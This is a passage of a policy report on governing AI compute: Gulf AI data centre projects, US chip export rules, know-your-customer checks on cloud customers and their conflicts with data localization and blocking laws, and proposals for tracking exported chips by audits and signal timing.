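The draft was still under review in June, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the Saudi government has not enacted it.

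### The AI campuses

Two state-backed companies lead the Gulf's AI construction, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain.

G42's largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. Its first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. In late 2025, the target date for the first 200 megawatts was the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). The project has slipped a little. On 8 December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the phase's two buildings were finished and about to enter commissioning,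 the testing before a data centre starts work.

Humain has several smaller projects and a very large target. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were already serving Humain's customers. Humain's newest agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips. Of its 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dates from November 2025, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026).

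| Project | Operator | Capacity | Status | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | OpenAI and Oracle | 200 MW | Entering commissioning | UAE government bodies and companies, among others |
| Stargate UAE, the rest | OpenAI and Oracle | 800 MW | Planned | The same |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | Not settled | 4 GW | Planned | Probably American companies' customers in Asia and Africa |
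| Humain with AMD | Humain | Not stated | Running | Customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad |
| Humain with Nvidia | Humain | Up to 84 MW | First phase due from late 2026 | An American customer for 50 MW |
| Humain with xAI | Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Planned | Not stated |

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing needs about 500,000 chips. On that basis, the first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about 100,000 chips. If each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the site would have about a sixth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. At the full gigawatt, it would have somewhat less capacity than Colossus 2 already has.

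The Gulf doesn't yet have a cluster to match the largest American ones, but Stargate UAE's first phase would be big enough for serious training. Its backers talk mainly about inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The same hardware would also allow OpenAI to train models.

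### Energy, money and diplomacy

Local data rules can't explain a 5-gigawatt campus, because the UAE's hospitals and banks would need only a small part of it. The UAE has about 11 million people, so the campus would provide about 450 watts per resident. All of India's data centres together run at about one watt per resident, and that figure would stay below ten even if developers filled all the land they have set aside.

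Localization has probably contributed to the region's ordinary cloud business. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, lists the UAE among the countries whose rules make cloud companies build locally or give up the market. But Heyes also thinks such rules can deter investors in smaller markets, and names energy as the main factor in where very large data centres go. The Gulf's oil and gas can power the extra cooling that a desert site needs. The UAE also had the shortest construction times in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' comparison.

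The US and UAE governments unveiled the campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework. Energy and money don't explain the timing, since Abu Dhabi had both long before 2025. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

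In October 2025 the United States approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Although G42 had power, money and a nearly identical legal setting, it did not get a licence until November. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes G42 executives travelling to Washington repeatedly to secure one. Energy and capital made the Gulf a plausible place for huge clusters, but American policy determined when the chips would arrive and who could own them.

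Concern about data influenced the UAE, but it was more about ownership than location. Semafor traces G42's efforts to build secure systems to the US CLOUD Act, which the UAE saw as eroding its control over its data. A government with that worry wants a local company to own the machines. G42 also needed to satisfy American politicians who were suspicious of its Chinese links, and it cut its ties with Chinese firms in November 2023.

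### What Washington asked for in return

On 19 November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and commits the department to monitoring compliance. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first phase.

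The department didn't publish the requirements, and the Middle East Institute urged it to do so. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes them as part of a pattern in which the Trump administration applies, case by case, many of the customer checks and other controls from the abandoned Diffusion Framework.

G42 has described its own side in more detail. It keeps American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. The measures overlap with all three tools of compute-based oversight:

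| Tool | What G42 does or plans |
|---|---|
| Customer checks | Screens customers, staff and visitors, and doesn't let Chinese nationals work in its data centres |
| Chip tracking | Plans to verify continuously where the chips are and who controls them |
| Training-run reporting | Monitors computing use closely enough to notice a customer who may be training a very large model |

The details of the screening and monitoring come from Semafor's report, which relies partly on the company's own account. The UAE's ambassador in Washington adds in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that companies in the scheme undergo regular audits. G42 could notice a large training run without reporting it, and it has not said publicly what size of run it would report or to whom.

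The tracking is less advanced than the secure environment. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) dates G42's tracking plan to February 2026 and says it would replace periodic audits. G42 calls the planned system a "Common Operating Picture" and also wants to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that, after the two governments met in March, the State Department said the secure environment was already operating but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared picture.

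In July 2026 Washington went much further and let some buyers in the UAE import advanced chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which is separate from the general US programme for approved data centres. It applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
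- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise.

Other companies can apply, and the department considers their compliance records. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Saudi Arabia has no such arrangement, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), so Humain still depends on licences.

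The new rule may weaken oversight in one respect, because licences are a convenient way to impose conditions and the rule sets no new reporting duties for companies that no longer need one. Instead, it relies on the threat of removing them from the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) expects the security measures that companies adopted for earlier licences to shape what the department asks of others, though this is weaker than a written duty.

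It is also unclear how well the phrase "every end user" covers cloud customers. A company that rents computing from abroad uses the chips in the ordinary sense but never receives them, and US export law has generally treated the end user as whoever receives the goods. The November rule on supplying computing to Chinese companies closes part of this gap, but a large customer from another country, such as Brazil, might not need anyone's approval.

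G42 and Core42 can keep their approved status if they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, and otherwise they have to apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. If it means American ownership or headquarters, the U.S. government would gain the kind of authority over G42 that it already has over Oracle. Territory would be the only one of Hawkins and colleagues' three levels of sovereignty that was still Emirati. That would suit American overseers, but it would undo much of the independence that the UAE wanted from having its own AI company. At the March meeting, UAE officials wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards but also to preserve their country's sovereign decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

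Even without that change, both governments have authority at Stargate UAE because its operators will be American. At a Humain site with no American operator, Washington's only authority would come from the conditions on the chips. Both arrangements address American concerns about chips reaching China, and neither gives other countries any right to information. Since the detailed terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the approach works well enough to copy.

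### The Iranian attacks

In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location on a map, although the developers had not made the location public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

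The attacks exposed a weakness in data residency. Fierce Network's *Sovereign cloud and AI* points out that a customer who keeps everything at one local site can lose it all at once, and that some countries' rules forbid a backup abroad. A UAE hospital is in roughly this position unless an exception applies.

Neither Reuters nor Fierce Network reports that Gulf regulators relaxed their residency rules in response. The regulators could do so without new laws, because the UAE's health authorities can add exceptions and the central banks can approve foreign storage. A data embassy like Estonia's would also let a Gulf state store backups abroad under its own law.

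The war may also change the design of the AI campus. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, and the rest to become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

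If the plan goes ahead, it will scatter compute for reasons unrelated to data law. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, but the same two governments would have authority over all of them, so inspecting them would be easier than inspecting one campus in each of five countries. Underground sites would be harder for outsiders to assess, because Epoch AI's estimates rely partly on cooling equipment that satellites can see.

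The attacks also give governments a reason to keep the locations of AI chips secret. A register of every cluster's location would be as useful to an enemy choosing targets as to an overseer. Gulf governments may therefore be willing to share locations with Washington, which helps defend them, but much less willing to share them with an international body that includes Iran.

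## Know-your-customer checks and laws that keep records at home

A know-your-customer (KYC) check produces a file on the customer, and the government that wants to read the file is often in a different country from the company that holds it. Whether the company can send the file abroad depends mainly on its contents. Most of the laws that could block the transfer protect information about people. They may therefore block an owner's name but allow the name of the customer's company and the amount of computing it used, whereas China's law can block all three.

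### One check from sign-up to government file

Suppose a company in Munich rents 20,000 H100 chips in Frankfurt from a German reseller of an American cloud provider, and uses them for 90 days to train a model. Rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have covered most of this deal. The table shows how those rules would have treated each record. The entry for chip use is an inference, based on the provider's need for that figure to bill the reseller.

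| Step | What goes on record | Where the record goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign-up | The customer's name, address, email address and telephone number | Stays with the reseller in Germany |
| 2. Ownership | Anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or has substantial control over it | Stays with the reseller in Germany |
| 3. Payment and access | How the customer pays, where the money comes from and the IP addresses its staff use | Stays with the reseller in Germany |
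| 4. Chip use | The number of chips and hours | Crosses to the United States, probably under the reseller's name |
| 5. Training report | The fact of a large training run, with the details from steps 1 and 3 | Crosses to the United States, from the reseller to the provider |
| 6. Government file | The same report | Goes from the provider to the Commerce Department, inside the United States |

The US government's records would not necessarily name the company's owners. The reseller would have had to identify them, but the proposal did not list them among the details in a training report, so an American official would have had to ask for their names separately.

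The chip-use record gives an upper limit on the size of the training run. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 20,000 of them could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That exceeds the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, but the actual total would probably be below the threshold because chips run well below their peak speed during training. The proposal dealt with this uncertainty by requiring a report on any deal that could allow a foreign customer to train a model of the kind it covered.

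Different laws apply to different crossings. At step 5, one private company sends data to another, so the ordinary rules on transfers apply, and the reseller could use the contract clauses that the European Commission has approved. If the US government instead ordered the reseller to hand over the ownership file, the EU's blocking provisions would apply. Those provisions have much less force over a copy that is already lawfully in Virginia. A law that confined customer records to Germany would therefore matter most at step 5, where it would prevent the routine copy, while a law that only required the reseller to keep a copy in Germany would change nothing.

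### What the United States proposed in 2024

The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It would have carried out two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers under false names and soon switch servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the duties on foreign resellers and large training runs.

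Every American provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and collect the details in steps 1 to 3 from all its customers. It would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners, by any method that gave it a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed an account or last used it, whereas India requires at least five years. They would also have had to tell the department each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

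Foreign resellers would have needed programmes of the same standard. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have had ten days to supply it. The provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that turned out not to be following a programme. The department could therefore have inspected a German reseller's procedures without seeing any of its customers' names.

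For AI oversight, the proposal had two weaknesses. The minimum data did not include the number of chips a customer used. The bureau also left foreign subsidiaries out of its definition of an American provider, after companies argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still have been covered as a reseller, but one that owned its machines and signed its own contracts might not have been covered at all. Localization rules encourage American companies to set up subsidiaries of this kind, as Amazon has done in Germany.

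The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order. This removed the legal basis for the reseller duties and the training reports. The separate 2021 order stayed in force, so the identity checks kept their legal basis but remained a proposal.

### The industry's objections

Two American trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the i2Coalition of internet infrastructure companies, objected to the 2024 proposal. They argued that it could require more than foreign data law allows and could drive customers to providers outside the United States. The groups had an interest in opposing the checks because their members would have had to pay for them, but Heim and colleagues, who favour KYC checks, had similar worries.

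The Bureau of Industry and Security had already answered comments about foreign law on an earlier notice from 2021. It claimed that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, which it did not name. Most company names are unprotected, but the GDPR protects owners' names as personal data, and usually the IP addresses of individual staff too. It is doubtful that an exemption covers routine reports. The GDPR's exception for important reasons of public interest covers only interests that EU or national law recognises. European laws against hacking might support disclosure in a particular investigation, but they are a much weaker basis for reporting every large training run.

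The argument that American providers would lose customers depends on what those customers need. A firm that wants an ordinary web server can easily find a European host, but one that wants 20,000 H100s has few sellers to choose from, most of them American. India also offers some evidence against the argument. It has required cloud providers to record customers' identity, ownership and purpose since 2022, and American cloud companies have since promised to invest tens of billions of dollars there. But India's rule covers every provider in the country, so customers there can't avoid it by choosing a foreign company. The American proposal would have covered only American providers and their resellers.

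### The rule on remote access

The United States now has a narrower rule that requires data centres to find out whether their large customers are Chinese. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 744.24). According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import.

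Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is easiest to understand as a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Then

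12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3.

A data centre can provide 758 H100s (11,994,592 TPP) without crossing the threshold, but a 759th would take it over (12,010,416 TPP). With newer chips that each match two and a half H100s, the limit would be about 300 chips.

This threshold is low, at less than 1 per cent of the estimated capacity of Oracle's site on Batam. Even at peak speed, 758 H100s would need about five months to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin. At the 34 per cent of peak that Heim and colleagues assumed, the chips would need about 15 months. The low figure makes more sense for inference. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on American chips as well as training them.

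#### Adding up linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer over several connected sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s in each of three countries and the sites were linked in this way, all 1,500 would count towards the threshold.

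| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with three linked sites | 23.7 million in total | Yes |
| One operator with three separate sites | 7.9 million at each | No |
| Three unrelated operators | 7.9 million at each | No |

Localization could affect this calculation. If each country's law stopped the operator from copying data abroad, the three sites would no longer replicate data as a unified whole, and the operator could argue that they were not linked. The customer would still have 1,500 chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers, so some may divide their systems even where no data law requires it.

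The last row of the table shows that the rule doesn't fix the old weakness of KYC checks, because it doesn't combine the records of unrelated companies.

#### What an operator has to know

To comply, a data centre operator needs to know four things about its large customers:

1. Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The bureau expects data centres to look for direct and indirect ownership or control.
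2. Whether the customer passes the computing on to someone else, because the rule also covers indirect access.
3. How much computing the customer gets across all linked sites.
4. What the customer uses it for, at least if it claims an exemption. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

The fourth is the hardest. A company like ByteDance could use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model. An operator would see from its billing records how many chips a customer used but not what they were used for, so it would have to trust the customer or monitor the work more closely.

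A company cannot escape liability by choosing not to ask about its customers. In its 2024 proposal, the bureau defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The bureau described this definition as similar to the one in the export regulations. The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Johor starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold two years after it bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

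Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule doesn't require operators to send a file on each large customer to Washington. But records are likely to cross borders anyway. An exporter that sells chips to the Johor data centre has to consider who will use them, so it will probably ask the operator about its Chinese customers. An operator that applies for a licence will have to tell the bureau about those customers directly.

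#### Ownership and location

Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

This gives localization laws a new drawback in those countries. If Brazil requires hospital AI to run in São Paulo, an American cloud company can bring in the chips without this licence. If Brazil also requires a Brazilian operator, that operator has to apply for one. The US government would lose its authority over the operator but could set conditions before the chips arrived.

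The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and its possible penalties include import restrictions and tighter licensing. It might count a host country among them if that country's blocking provision kept operators from answering American questions.

#### What is still uncertain

The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how computing power is added up to be key issues for comment. It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, since the rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If they count together, ten unrelated customers with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold.

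Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case. The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy more American chips, but much less so for one that already has all it needs.

The bureau's legal authority over computing services is also unclear. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a bill that would give the bureau explicit power to regulate remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was waiting in a Senate committee. One of its Senate sponsors argued that the bureau lacked the authority to require licences for such access. The November rule avoids some of this problem by controlling chips according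 to how a data centre will use them, but Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are open to challenge.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with conditions that varied by destination, and would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

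The older rule counted the chips a buyer received, while the new threshold counts the computing a data centre provides to particular customers, wherever the chips came from and whenever they arrived. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes an exception in the older rule that would have let small buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new measure is more useful for overseeing rented compute, but an official can't check it from shipping records and has to rely on the operator's records of its customers.

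Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive. One is an exception that helps chip manufacturers. The other keeps the worldwide scope of American authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that scope, the remote-access rule would not cover many of the chips in foreign data centres.

### What blocking provisions stop

China has two clear blocking provisions and the EU has two weaker ones. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have rules that could sometimes have a similar effect. The table shows whether each would block the transfer of three items in a KYC file, assuming the customer is a company and the US government asks for the records.

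| Provision | What it does | A person's name | The company's name | The company's chip use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 | Recognises foreign orders for personal data only under a treaty, unless another ground for transfer applies | Often | No, unless it identifies a person | No |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Makes cloud providers prevent foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU if it would conflict with EU or national law | No; the GDPR applies | Perhaps, if it is confidential | Perhaps, if it is confidential |
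| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Does the same for personal information | Yes | No, unless it identifies a person | No |
| India's 2025 privacy Rules, rule 15 | Lets the government set conditions for giving personal data to foreign states, once in force | Only if the government sets such conditions | No | No |
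| Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, Article 29 | Allows transfers on certain grounds if they don't harm national security or vital interests | Perhaps | No | No |
| UAE federal privacy law, Articles 22 and 23 | Sets general conditions for transfers, with a ground for international judicial cooperation | Perhaps | No | No |
| Dubai International Financial Centre's data protection law, Article 28 | Makes companies check that an authority's request is valid and proportionate | It may delay disclosure | No | No |

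These answers are approximate. Contracts, bank secrecy or national security law could protect a record that the listed provision does not cover. If the customer were an individual, the chip-use record would be personal data too.

Outside China, the provisions protect people's names much more than facts about companies. This complicates KYC checks because a company's ultimate owners are people. The remote-access rule is less affected because its main test is where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. A Frankfurt operator could report "ultimate parent in Shenzhen" without naming anyone, but it might still need people's names to work out who controls a chain of shell companies.

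Article 32 of the Data Act could hinder foreign access even to records about companies. Where no treaty applies, a provider can comply with a foreign order that conflicts with European law only if the foreign legal system requires reasons and proportionality, the order is specific, and a court can review the provider's objection. An American order for records of one suspect's chip use might pass this test. A standing duty to report every large customer probably wouldn't, because it doesn't target a particular customer. It is also unclear whether the article protects a provider's own billing records or mainly concerns what customers store.

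China's Article 36 is much broader because it covers any data stored in the country. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspension of the company's business. A data centre in Guizhou would need Beijing's approval to give an American law enforcement body even an anonymous total. It is debatable whether the Bureau of Industry and Security always acts as a law enforcement body, but a Chinese cloud company would be unwise to answer its requests without approval.

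### Ways round the conflict

#### Treaties

A treaty is the most reliable solution because it can make disclosure lawful in both countries. Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act both recognise foreign orders based on an international agreement. But existing agreements don't fit KYC checks well. Mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one country gathers evidence for another, are mostly for criminal cases, and so are the agreements that Britain and Australia have signed under the US CLOUD Act. Renting 20,000 chips is not a crime, so American officials could use these agreements only if they already suspected an offence, such as a breach of export rules.

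Governments could negotiate a treaty for compute records. Hawkins and colleagues found AI chips in public clouds in 33 countries, and a separate agreement between each pair of those countries would mean 528 agreements. A single agreement with a common reporting form would be far simpler, but all the important hosts would need to join. Of these, China is the least likely to give up control of its records.

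#### Checks by the host government

The host government could also carry out the checks and keep the files. American officials would send it the name of a company they suspected, and it would say whether that company was renting chips in the country and, if so, how many. Germany, for example, could search German companies' ownership records without sending them to Washington.

India is closer than the EU to being able to track frontier compute, because its cloud providers already keep the necessary customer records. In Germany, for example, officials would have no such records to search. Indian officials would still have to ask each provider about chip use.

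This method works best when the overseer already has a suspect. It works poorly for finding an unknown customer that rents 5,000 chips in each of four countries, because no host would see anything unusual. The overseer also has to trust that the host checked properly, and the US government may not want to reveal whom it suspects.

#### Reports without personal data

Operators could instead report large customers routinely but leave out all information about individuals. A report might contain only the number and type of chips, the dates, and the customer's legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use for companies. If the same code appeared in reports from three countries over the same 90 days, the reports would show that one customer was using chips in all three.

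| Place | H100s | Most operations possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 5,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mumbai | 6,000 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Johor | 9,000 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Together | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The three could reach 10^26 operations together but not individually. The GDPR would rarely block the report, because it would not name any person. The Data Act might block it if the customer's chip use was a trade secret, but a provider could require customers to agree to such reports before renting a large cluster. That agreement would make it harder to argue that disclosure broke a duty of confidence.

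The obvious way to cheat is to use three companies with three codes. Catching this requires information about owners, the most protected part of the file. Adding host-government checks could solve much of the problem. The host would verify the owners at home and add only a code for the ultimate parent company to each report. If the parent was an individual, the host could keep the name and issue a code instead, but all hosts would have to use the same code for the same person. The GDPR would still treat this code as personal data if someone could trace it back to the person, so this last step would probably need an agreement too.

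#### Conditions on chips

The United States has already used a cruder method on customers in China by making their access to chips conditional on the records. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for exporting chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing most of them. The rule, published on GovInfo, requires the applicant to describe the buyer's KYC procedures to the bureau. If the buyer rents out computing, the applicant must also list the buyer's intended remote users that are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

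The list would therefore pass from a Chinese data centre to an American exporter such as Nvidia, and then to the US government. The data centre might argue that Article 36 doesn't apply because it is giving the list to a private company, not a law enforcement body. Beijing could reply that everyone involved knows the list will reach the US government. If the data centre withheld the list, it would avoid trouble with Beijing, but the bureau would go back to judging the application under the stricter standard, which normally leads to refusal.

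Under the condition, a company that keeps its records at home doesn't get the chips, whereas a company that refuses to comply with a court order risks a penalty. The method can therefore work without a treaty and against a strict blocking provision, but only with buyers who want American chips. It doesn't settle which country's law should prevail.

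## Tracking chips after export

A customer check is only useful if the operator still has the chips it bought. An export licence records where the buyer said the chips would go, but American officials have few ways to confirm later that they are still there. The main American proposal to address this is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was about to attach to its annual defence bill in early December 2026. The act is meant to detect chips sent illegally to China, a narrower purpose than overseeing frontier AI. It could be harder to apply where localization produces many small sites run by local companies.

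### How many chips go astray

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says chips are indisputably being diverted to China and other unauthorised countries, but that the exact volume is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days under the assumptions Heim and colleagues used, but they are probably spread over many buyers.

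FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants location checks on chips, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. If each chip sold for $30,000 to $60,000, which is a guess, that would be 17,000 to 33,000 chips. A year at that rate would come to somewhat less than the think tank's middle figure for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that the total has become large.

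FDD Action also argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security can't keep up with diversion on this scale. The Chip Security Act would add few staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention visits to foreign data centres, so the office seems to assume that companies or existing staff would do most of the checking.

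### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, gives the vote as 42 to 0. By July the bill was due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks.

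On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the bill in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over 50 years, so the Act will probably become law, but the final text was still to come on 4 December.

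The most recent public wording is from June. In Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The amendment names three methods:

- **On-site audits.** Someone periodically visits the approved destination and checks or counts the chips. The amendment leaves open whether that person works for a government, the chip-maker or a private auditor.
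- **Certification by the operator.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically attests that it can account for all its chips. It also has to show that it keeps secure control of them, including during repair and disposal.
- **Timed signals.** A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes.

The department could accept other methods that give it significant confidence, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would also have to explain how the rules apply in "nations with data localization laws or data privacy laws", and be flexible where those laws call for a new approach. The drafters evidently expected localization laws to interfere with tracking, but they left the department to find a solution.

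Successive drafts have given the department more time and more discretion. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, shows the first deadline moving from 180 days after enactment to one year. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might need no security mechanism until December 2027. Rehman, who has no legal background, calculates in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. The version Rehman quotes, which the House committee passed in March, required companies to report when a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In Huizenga's June text, the department "may" require such reports.

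The bill excludes chips inside the United States, so it could not produce a register of most frontier clusters. It would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help governments verify a treaty on AI.

### What a timed signal can prove

The timing method relies on a physical limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no reply can arrive faster than that. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance in kilometres of

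d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip, so the chip signs it with a secret key. If someone copied that key to another device, that device could reply instead, and the timing would show only how far away it could be.

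Whether 500 kilometres is precise enough depends on where the server is and what the overseer wants to know.

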